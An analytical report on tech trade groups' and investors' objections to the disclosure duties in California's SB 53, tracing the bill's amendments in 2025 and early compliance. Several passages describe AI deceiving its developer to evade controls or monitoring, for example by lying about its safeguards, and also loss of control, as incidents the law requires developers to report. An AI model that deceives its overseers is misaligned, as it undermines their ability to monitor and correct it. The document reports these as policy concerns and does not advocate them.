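# Tech trade associations' and investors' objections to the disclosure duties in California's SB 53

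## What SB 53 required, and who opposed it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents and send certain reports to the state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. While the bill was in the legislature, technology trade associations objected to the disclosures it would require, and venture investors later raised their own complaints. The bill changed considerably during those months, so some complaints that fitted the July text were out of date by September.

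### SB 1047 and the Working Group

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have regulated how companies built and released models as well as what they disclosed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, summarises its terms. The earlier bill covered models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen these rules, and a developer whose model caused deaths or property damage could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30%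 for a repeat offence. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence.

He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply the evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release that Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after SB 53 passed, states that the group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. The report recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", with more openness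 about developers' safety practices, a system for reporting serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out these recommendations, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted passages from the report to argue that the bill departed from them.

### How the text changed in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). For its first six months, the bill contained almost nothing that a trade association would oppose. The 27 March version protected employees who reported dangerous activity at an AI company and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Staff recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 8 April, that the committee had received no timely opposition. The committee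 passed the bill 13–0, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. The bill contained no disclosure duty at either vote, so the unanimous votes don't show how the later text would have fared.

Wiener added the disclosure duties to the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group's report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), describes them. A "large developer" would have to publish a safety and security protocol, issue a transparency report with each new model, publish its assessments of risk from models it used internally, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General. The committee passed the bill 10–0 at its hearing that day, with amendments that on balance enlarged these duties, most notably by adding yearly independent audits from 2030. The Assembly put those amendments into the text the next day.

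The first vote against the bill came on 29 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it 11–1. The Assembly amended it on 2 September and again on 5 September, and the text that resulted was much narrower: the audits were gone, and the fullest duties fell only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is the version the legislature passed. LegiScan gives the Assembly vote on 12 September as 59–7 and the Senate's agreement the next day as 29–8. (In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) the Assembly figure is 45–7, but the office had no roll call when it printed that number.)

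### What the law makes developers disclose

The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer", and some duties apply only to these companies.

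Most of the required documents concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that arises when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

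As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set them out in September, the disclosure duties are four.

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which earlier drafts called the safety and security protocol. The company must describe how it decides whether a model is capable of catastrophic harm, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters from training that a thief would need to run the model. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state doesn't set a required level of safety, but each company is legally bound to follow the rules it writes for itself.

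Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a company below the revenue threshold, the report is short and covers items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can satisfy the duty with a system card or model card, the technical summary that many companies already publish alongside a model.

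Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and theft of model weights or loss of control over a model if either results in death or injury. They also include one kind of event that need not hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the example of a developer that catches a model lying, during routine testing, about how well its safeguards are working.

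The last duty concerns a company's internal use of its own models, including before release. A large frontier developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to OES.

The framework and the transparency report are public, while incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law. Developers may redact trade secrets from the public documents, along with anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. A large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million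 per violation.

### The trade associations

California's legislative committees list the organisations that have taken a position on a bill, and they separate plain opposition from "oppose unless amended". An organisation in the second group opposes the bill as written but offers to drop its opposition if the author makes specific changes. The table combines the Assembly committee staff's lists for the hearings of 16 July and 11 September with the dates of the associations' own letters.

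| Association | Whom it represents | Position | On record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies | Oppose | 16 July, 11 September |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Silicon Valley employers | Oppose | 16 July, 11 September |
| Consumer Technology Association (CTA) | More than 1,200 American companies; organises the CES trade show | Oppose; asked for a veto of the August text | Letter of 12 August; 11 September |
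| Business Software Alliance (BSA) | Makers of business software | Oppose | Letter of 21 August; 11 September |
| California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) | California businesses in all sectors | Oppose unless amended | Letter of 12 July; 16 July, 11 September |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Computer, communications and internet companies | Oppose unless amended | Letter of 12 July; 16 July, 11 September |
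| TechNet | Technology companies | Oppose unless amended | Letter of 12 July; 16 July, 11 September |
| Insights Association | Market research and data analytics firms | Oppose unless amended | 16 July, 11 September |

The Los Angeles County Business Federation, a general business group, also appears among the opponents in September.

These positions address different versions of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in September that some advocates might not have had time to revise their views since the latest amendments. The warning doesn't apply to CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, whose joint letter, quoted by the committee, refers to the 5 September text by date. They thanked Wiener for the improvements but asked for more changes. The warning matters much more for the Consumer Technology Association (2025) and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), in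 *Senate Bill 53* (2025). Both wrote in August about the enlarged July version, and both devoted much of their letters to the third-party audits that Wiener then removed. Both groups stayed on the September list, but we can't tell from the August letters what they thought of the bill that passed.

Other accounts also tend not to distinguish between the two grades of opposition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed CalChamber and BSA together under "Opposition", in a list it verified on 9 September, and left out Chamber of Progress. KQED, in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, likewise named CalChamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group simply as opponents.

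The public record only partly shows which AI developers backed these groups. The Business Software Alliance listed its forty members in a footnote to its letter, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, IBM and Databricks. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reported that CCIA and Chamber of Progress count some of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI among their members, but did not say which company belongs to which group.

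The developers took a softer line than their associations. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed and told legislators that it would formalise what many frontier companies already did. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step", and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonisation with the federal government. Neither Meta nor OpenAI had opposed the bill in public, according to a Politico report cited in *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. OpenAI did, however, belong to BSA, which opposed the bill outright. It may have been content to let BSA object on its behalf, or the other 39 members may have outweighed it. BSA's letter does not show which, so it is safest to attribute its arguments only to the association.

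### Did the associations ask for a veto?

In August, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him "in their current form". SB 53 had changed by the time it reached him.

It is less clear whether CCIA and Chamber of Progress sought a veto. The day after the signing, Lima-Strong wrote that both had called on Newsom to veto the bill, but CCIA's press releases from those weeks do not support this. On 15 September, CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) criticised SB 53 for its focus on large developers but did not ask the governor to reject it. Four weeks later, CCIA (2025) urged vetoes of two other bills, AB 1064 and SB 771. Its only comment on SB 53, by then law, was that it remained concerned about the cumulative effect of SB 53 and another measure on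 innovation.

Both associations had asked for a veto of SB 1047 the year before. CCIA said so in its statement on that veto, and Chamber of Progress, in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), publicised a joint letter whose signers included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Lima-Strong may have seen 2025 letters that the associations did not publicise, or may have attributed the 2024 request to SB 53. CCIA's best-documented position on SB 53 is "oppose unless amended". Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright from July, so a veto request from it would not be surprising.

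### The investors

Venture capital firms have a different stake, since they finance young companies that might one day train a frontier model or build on someone else's. The most prominent in this debate, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is on none of the committee lists from July or September, so it registered no formal position there. In comments quoted by Lima-Strong after Newsom signed the bill, Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, credited the law with "some thoughtful provisions" for startups but faulted it for regulating how developers build the technology, which he thought would favour the biggest companies. He wanted Congress to take the lead.

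The American Innovators Network, which says it speaks for "Little Tech" (entrepreneurs and start-ups), is missing from the same lists. Its executive director, Vanessa Day, responded to the signing on 30 September in its *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). She said she shared the aim of greater transparency but feared that regulating AI "at the model level" would leave small companies facing fifty different state regimes. The network named no founders or funders in that statement and did not mention a16z. Day's complaint resembles McCune's, but that alone does not show that she speaks for his firm.

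## Trade secrets and security: the objections to publishing safety documents

The associations worried that the disclosures in SB 53 might let competitors learn trade secrets and attackers learn how to steal a model or get around its safeguards. How serious these worries are depends on where each document goes. Some go on a public website, some go only to the state, and one provision of the July text would have given an auditor access to the company's files.

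### The safety framework

The 8 July text required a large developer to publish a safety and security protocol describing nine items "in specific detail", including its testing procedures, mitigations and cybersecurity practices. CalChamber and its allies objected to that phrase in a letter of 12 July, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length. They argued that methods improve, and that a company should not have to keep using a weaker technique because a published document names it. They also argued that a detailed account of how a company guards its unreleased model weights would help thieves, and compared publishing one to a bank posting online where its cameras are, how its guards work and how often it empties the vault.

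The point about outdated techniques was the weaker of the two, because a developer could change its protocol at any time, as long as it published any material change and the reasons for it.

In August, after the committee had added a tenth item on the capability thresholds a company uses to judge whether a model is dangerous, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) warned that publishing the protocol "risks creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". BSA was referring to the risk assessments and mitigations, so by "bad actors" it probably meant people who want to misuse a model rather than steal one. BSA gave no example, but a person seeking help with a pathogen would want to know which requests the developer tests for and which filters they would have to get past.

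The redaction clause already let a developer black out security-sensitive details. BSA's letter never mentions the clause, and the coalition raised it only separately from its argument, in a list of further requests near the end.

The September amendments removed the words "specific detail", and the item on model weights shows the effect. The July wording comes from the committee's analysis, and the September wording from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law.

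| | July text | September text, now law |
|---|---|---|
| How the company must describe the item | "in specific detail" | "how the large frontier developer approaches" it |
| What it must describe | "cybersecurity practices and how the large developer secures unreleased model weights" | "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" |
| Threats covered | Unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders or outsiders | The same |

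A developer might keep its weights on encrypted servers, require two employees to approve any copy, and have an alarm that goes off when outgoing traffic passes a set level. Under the July wording, it would have had to set out each control and explain how it works. It could have redacted the alarm level, but would have had to describe and justify the redaction. It would also have had to describe its other cybersecurity practices in the same detail, because the July text did not limit that part of the item to model weights.

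Under the September wording, the company can say that it restricts access to staff who need it, requires more than one approval for transfers and monitors outgoing traffic. It can leave out the alarm level, so it has nothing to redact or justify. In the coalition's comparison, the bank now has to disclose that it has cameras and guards, but not where the cameras point.

The same amendments also dropped requirements that a developer explain how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments and whether it can promptly shut down the copies of a model it controls. But the new text requires a company to "comply with" its framework, whereas the July text required it only to "write, implement" and publish one. The final duty therefore binds companies more explicitly to documents that can be much vaguer, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise, such as one to monitor its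 traffic appropriately.

The coalition also cited the Working Group report, which distinguishes general information about risks from details of particular weaknesses. According to the Working Group, developers can publish general information without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. It advises more care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities", which developers should disclose only after warning those who can fix them.

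This passage supports the coalition's complaint about the July wording, which could have led companies to disclose details of their defences. But it also supports the basic duty to publish. The September text requires general information, such as a company's threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, rather than concrete vulnerabilities, such as a working method for defeating one of its filters. In its September letter, the coalition thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail required.

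### What a company may black out

The redaction clause was in the 8 July text and became law almost unchanged. It lets developers withhold trade secrets, security-sensitive details and anything they must withhold to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years and describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the concerns behind it allow. So companies could withhold trade secrets under every version of the disclosure duties. The associations objected to companies having to explain their redactions, and wanted them to be able to withhold more.

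Chamber of Progress argued that the explanation could itself "inadvertently expose business-sensitive strategies or vulnerabilities", but in many cases it would not. If the developer in the example blacks out its alarm level and writes that an intruder who knew the number could stay below it, an intruder would learn almost nothing from that explanation.

A harder case is a company that has found, but not yet fixed, a gap in its monitoring of contractors' accounts, because an honest label such as "a gap in our monitoring of contractors" would reveal it. Under the clause, the description need only go as far as security permits, so the company could simply write "removed to protect cybersecurity." It could do much the same for a training method that its rivals do not suspect exists.

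Redactions still carry some risk because they show that a company is hiding something, and roughly where. If a new one appears under "contractor access" this year, an attentive reader may guess why. The clause also offers no way to get a redaction approved in advance, so the company must judge for itself how little it can say. A lawyer who fears that the Attorney General will later find the explanation for a redaction too thin may advise the company to disclose more than is safe. Chamber of Progress identified a real problem, but the clause's wording deals with the worst of it.

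In its July letter, the coalition asked that companies be allowed to redact "other confidential or proprietary information" in addition to trade secrets and cybersecurity information. The redaction clause already covered public safety, national security and compliance with other laws as well. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Some confidential material falls outside that definition, such as an embarrassing test result of no use to a competitor. But an exception for everything confidential would have removed most of what the duty covered, because a company's risk assessment is normally confidential until the company publishes it.

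The coalition could more easily have defended a narrower request, to protect third parties' information. The clause covers the developer's trade secrets and cybersecurity but does not mention those of a cloud provider or an outside evaluator. A developer might be able to rely on the exception for complying with other laws, but the text is unclear. The coalition does not raise this issue in the passages of its letters that the committee quoted.

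By September the coalition had changed its request. Its letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, said that making developers justify redactions was "less effective" than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information at all. Readers can see that a redacted document is missing something, and usually learn the type of reason, but under an exemption they could not tell whether a document was complete. Wiener did not make the change.

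### The transparency report and model cards

The July text would have required a large developer to publish more than its procedures in the report that accompanies a new model. The report would also have had to include the results of its risk assessments and mitigation tests, including those carried out by outside contractors, and to state how much access the contractors had before release and how the developer had limited their work. The committee's amendments that month added a requirement to disclose whether the model had reached a danger threshold. They also required the developer to give its reasons for every release the protocol covered, whereas the 8 July text had required reasons only for a release that would pose a catastrophic risk.

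Chamber of Progress said that publishing safety reports would reduce a developer's competitive advantage and that malicious actors could exploit "disclosed model weaknesses or mitigation gaps". The Consumer Technology Association mentioned "competitive risks" from the timing and scope of the reports but did not explain them.

The security argument is stronger for the report than for the framework. If a developer reports that a filter often fails on a certain kind of request, a would-be misuser learns what to try, although the developer could redact that finding on public safety grounds. The competitive argument is less persuasive, because the report comes out around the time of the model's release and rivals can soon test the model's abilities for themselves. They might still learn from the report how the developer tested the model and why it decided to release it, which their own tests could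 not show.

The committee argued for publishing results by citing the Working Group's comparison of AI developers to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models. If a company described only its testing procedures, the public would not learn that the tests had gone badly.

The coalition wanted to abolish the separate report and let developers use their existing model cards, with only "a high-level summary of evaluations" and a note of any third-party involvement. It got most of this. The law kept the transparency report but requires summaries instead of full results, and it lets a model card serve as the report if the card contains every required item. In July the committee complained that model cards varied widely in depth, which could make some models look safer than they were.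 The law now sets minimum contents for the largest developers, but summaries can still vary in length.

In its floor analysis of 12 September, the Senate Rules Committee (2025) reprinted Chamber of Progress's July letter, which complained about "detailed transparency reports". This made the argument look more current than it was, because the bill now called for summaries. The letter's point about explaining redactions still applied.

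Anthropic made the main industry case in favour of the duties. In its supporting letter, quoted in the privacy committee's September analysis, it pointed out that it already published system cards for its models and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it evaluates and mitigates risks. It said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches, and warned that without the law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This partly answers Chamber of Progress, because a company loses less by publishing when its main rivals must publish too. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since a law based on its existing practice would cost it relatively little.

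Other evidence supports its account of what companies already did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by a research group that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied included a commitment to protect model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank analysis covering developments through June 2026, found that the state measures that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. These findings answer the claim that publishing any account of security is reckless, but not the coalition's July complaint, because companies writing voluntary policies chose how much to reveal. The legislature wrote into the law that major developers already published frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

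### Assessments of internal use

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The July text therefore required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule they set themselves. The committee defended this requirement by arguing that the most serious risks might emerge well before release. The Working Group had also called for oversight of internal testing, because a capable model might learn to deceive its developer or get around controls.

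The September amendments replaced publication with the confidential summaries that large developers now send to OES. The office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets the state share incident reports and whistleblower reports with other parts of government, but it does not list these summaries among the documents that can be shared. OES's yearly public safety report covers only incidents, so the public may never learn what the summaries contain. The committee's staff called the July bill a "holistic transparency framework", but in September they dropped "holistic" and said the bill would give "some insight".

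In its September letter, the coalition still called reporting every three months unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from OES. It said the requirement could make the public less safe without "ironclad safeguards".

The complaint about frequency overlooked the option of "another reasonable schedule", which means the law does not fix the reporting interval at three months. The law does not define "reasonable", however, so a company that wanted to report once a year would be taking some risk.

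The worry about theft is better founded. The summaries' exemption from public-records requests prevents journalists and competitors from obtaining them that way, but it does not stop hackers. The law requires OES to prevent unauthorised access but sets no technical standard, and a single office holding summaries from several leading developers would be an attractive target. The redaction clause poses another problem, which the quoted parts of the coalition's letter do not mention. It applies when a developer "publishes documents", but developers do not publish these summaries, so read literally, the clause gives them no right to redact trade secrets from them. Developers can still protect trade secrets by leaving out details that OES does not need, because they write the summaries themselves.

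To support this objection, the coalition again quoted the Working Group's passage on vulnerabilities, this time as a warning against "this level of disclosure". That reads too much into the passage, which is about what developers should make public. A confidential summary is not public, and it need not describe an unfixed weakness. The coalition would have had a stronger argument if it had questioned whether OES could keep the summaries secret.

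### Third-party audits

The committee's July amendments would have given an outsider the deepest access. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had substantially followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would have seen all the material the company produced to comply with the act and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The company would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days.

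BSA objected that auditors would need to see trade secrets and possibly personal data, and that giving them access to the AI system could create a security risk. It also said, wrongly, that the bill offered "no protection" for confidential information in the summary. The July amendments exempted the summaries from the public records law and barred the Attorney General from including in the annual report any information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

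BSA had a stronger argument about the auditors themselves. The audit provision did not require them to keep information confidential, so a developer would have had to require that by contract. Under the bill's whistleblower rules, such a contract could not have prevented an auditor from reporting certain dangers or violations to the authorities.

BSA also argued that the auditing profession was too immature. It said that companies had few established ways to choose a competent auditor and that auditors had no uniform standards to apply. CTA also opposed the audits, citing their feasibility, scope and privacy risks. The committee had accepted that auditing was undeveloped, so it delayed the requirement until 2030, hoping that known future demand would help create the market. BSA doubted that this would happen in time.

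BSA suggested that companies instead assess themselves using federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This would keep secrets inside the company but remove the independent check that the audit was meant to provide. The committee had compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. BSA made a better point when it asked how anyone could audit compliance with a vague protocol, though the July text already partly addressed this with an instruction that auditors report any passage too unclear to check.

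Wiener removed the audit requirement in September, but the law still requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors.

### What companies have published under the law

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so on 19 December 2025, before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explained how the company protected model weights. It added that much of the framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years. At least in Anthropic's own case, this fits its earlier claim that the law would formalise existing practice.

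By the summer of 2026 more companies had followed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The institute had supported SB 53, so it was likely to want more disclosure than the associations did. It also linked the new documents to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so they cannot be attributed to California's law alone.

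The index gives little support to the fear that the final law would force companies to publish detailed instructions for attackers. A framework that does not even state a numerical threshold is unlikely to show attackers how to get past a company's security. The same vagueness makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company is keeping its promises. The institute credited Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits, so one leading developer has voluntarily accepted, at least in principle, something the associations opposed as a legal duty.

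The institute's finding covers how much companies wrote, but not what they blacked out or whether an attacker has learned anything useful from the rest. Even after a successful attack, it would be hard to tell whether the published framework had helped. Investigators would have to show that the attacker relied on it, when the same information might have come from an employee, a research paper or the model itself.

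## Compliance burden: who is covered, what must be reported and what a mistake costs

Besides the danger of leaks, the associations objected to the work and legal exposure that SB 53 would create. A company would face these only if the bill covered it, and the test for coverage changed twice between July and September.

### Which developers have to comply

The 8 July text applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever the company's size. Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups. In September Wiener replaced the single category with two tiers and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The table shows each version's requirements for a company that had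 trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Company's annual revenue | 8 July | 17 July | September, now law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | All duties | None | Short report, incident reports, whistleblower rules |
| $100 million to $500 million | All duties | All duties | Short report, incident reports, whistleblower rules |
| More than $500 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

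The September amendments removed most duties for companies in the middle row but added a few for the smallest developers, which the 17 July text had not covered. The coalition of CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet missed the added duties when it told Wiener in its September letter that the bill covered frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

The coalition thought the bill should regulate models according to how dangerous they are, not who made them. Its example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a model comparable to those of much larger developers. In July it cited the Working Group's view that computing thresholds work best, if at all, as "an initial filter". By September it had a more directly relevant quotation from the Working Group, which had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, such as the revenue test that Wiener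 had now raised.

The Working Group gave two reasons for that caution, but only one is a strong objection to SB 53. The weaker one is that a size test would catch big companies in other industries that were merely exploring AI. A bank with $500 million in revenue falls under SB 53 only if it also trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay critical of the September text, estimated that about 9,100 American companies were above the revenue line, but conceded that those outside the AI industry would almost certainly license a model instead of building one.

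The other reason was that a size test may miss small companies with powerful models, and here the coalition was right. A developer with DeepSeek's skill and little revenue would have only the light duties, and if it used fewer than 10^26 operations it would have none. As the essay pointed out, being trained by a lean start-up does not make a model safer. In the findings of the enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require another law.

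A drawback of a test based on capability is that a company may not know what a model can do until it has built and tested it, whereas it can estimate its computing operations before it starts training. The coalition's approach would also have extended the bill to more small companies. Chamber of Progress complained in its letter that the bill burdened "startups and smaller companies" too much, but it also asked for thresholds based on capability and use, which could have covered more of those companies.

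Its complaint about start-ups does not fit the final law, though it had some basis in July, when the bill had no revenue condition. Even then, the bill's findings described the developers above the threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models, which few start-ups can do. Under the final law, a smaller frontier developer's short report needs only seven items, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and most of them would appear on an ordinary product page. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

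A start-up that adapts someone else's model probably has no duties under SB 53. A reader of *More on SB 53* questioned this, because the law adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). But that rule is part of the definition of a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing "the person" has used or intends to use, and the most natural reading excludes computing that another company paid for.

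### A cost threshold that was not in the bill

Chamber of Progress devoted a section of its July letter to the bill's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the 8 July text had no such threshold. It counted computing operations, regardless of their cost. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted the lack of a dollar figure and contrasted the bill with New York's RAISE Act, which covered models that cost at least $100 million to train.

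The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) made a similar mistake on 12 August, when it criticised "the arbitrary nature of measuring compute capability by cost". The bill contained a $100 million figure by then, but it referred to annual revenue. Both groups may have been thinking of SB 1047, which used training cost. CTA also attacked the New York bill in the same passage. Chamber of Progress may also have reused comments on an earlier draft, since it described the threshold as deciding "eligibility for protections", a phrase that fits a whistleblower bill better than a disclosure duty. The coalition read the text correctly and warned Wiener not to adopt a spending test as a fallback.

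It also objected that the July text let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, a decision it thought belonged to the legislature. Wiener conceded the point, and the Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

### What counts as catastrophic

All the main objectors called the bill's central terms vague or too broad. The July text counted a risk as catastrophic only if it involved a "dangerous capability", such as the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The coalition objected that ordinary software can already assist in a cyberattack. It asked Wiener to follow the Working Group's test of marginal risk, which is whether a model adds danger beyond that of older technology such as search engines. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) argued that nobody could measure whether a model had "materially contribute[d]"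 to a given number of deaths.

Chamber of Progress weakened its version of the argument by misquoting the bill. It said the definition covered models "materially likely" to cause harm, but the actual wording was "foreseeable and material risk".

The final September text dropped "dangerous capability" as a separate term and narrowed what it had covered. Suppose a criminal gang uses a chatbot to debug ransomware, then attacks a hospital network and causes more than $1 billion in damage. Under the July text, the model had assisted in a cyberattack, so a foreseeable risk of such an event could count as catastrophic. Under the final text, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and here the gang was in charge. The law also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, which comes close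 to the marginal-risk test.

The phrase "materially contribute" remained in the statute, as did the equally vague idea of a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The vagueness matters less for the safety framework, where each large developer sets its own danger thresholds, than after something goes wrong, when a company has to decide whether the event fits the statute's wording.

### Models that somebody else has modified

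Developers often release models that other companies then fine-tune or build into products. The coalition asked in July, and again in September, for a statement that the original developer has no obligations for a model that an unaffiliated party has substantially modified. *More on SB 53* explained the worry that a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but the text doesn't specify who must have modified it. If the weights are public, the original developer may not know that a modified version exists.

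Developers probably don't need to worry about owing transparency reports for models that strangers alter and release. The duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A stranger who releases an altered model is the one who has deployed that version.

The duty to report incidents is less clear. A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Suppose an anonymous programmer strips the safeguards from a publicly released model, the altered copy escapes its user's control and hurts someone, and the original developer reads about it in the news. The developer has now discovered the incident, but the law does not settle whether the altered copy is still one of "its" models. Latham & Watkins' summary, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, concluded that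 SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability". But the firm was contrasting the bill with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take steps to prevent misuse by others, so its conclusion does not answer this narrower question about reporting. The statement that the coalition wanted would probably have settled it, because it covered all of the original developer's obligations.

### Reporting an incident within 15 days

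BSA gave the clearest example of over-reporting, in which a clerical error briefly gives an employee access to a model's weights and the employee changes nothing. The August version of the bill listed any "unauthorized access" to model weights as a critical safety incident, so the company would have had to report the error to the Attorney General. BSA feared that the state would receive many such notices without becoming any safer.

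Under the September text, the company in BSA's example need not report the incident, because unauthorised access now counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary written after the signing, noted that the last amendments added this condition. The condition exempts much more than BSA's example required. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most capable model and had not yet hurt anyone with it, the company would not have to report the theft under this heading either. Wiener could have exempted harmless mistakes by staff and still required companies to report deliberate theft.

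He also removed an incident category that the committee had added in July. It would have required a developer to report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

The coalition argued that a company might not know all the facts within the 15-day deadline. The law partly addresses this, since an initial report needs only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use, and the developer may file an amended report when it learns more. The coalition repeated its July complaint in a September letter, and the passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted do not mention amended reports. The deadline was also longer than the 72 hours allowed in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed.

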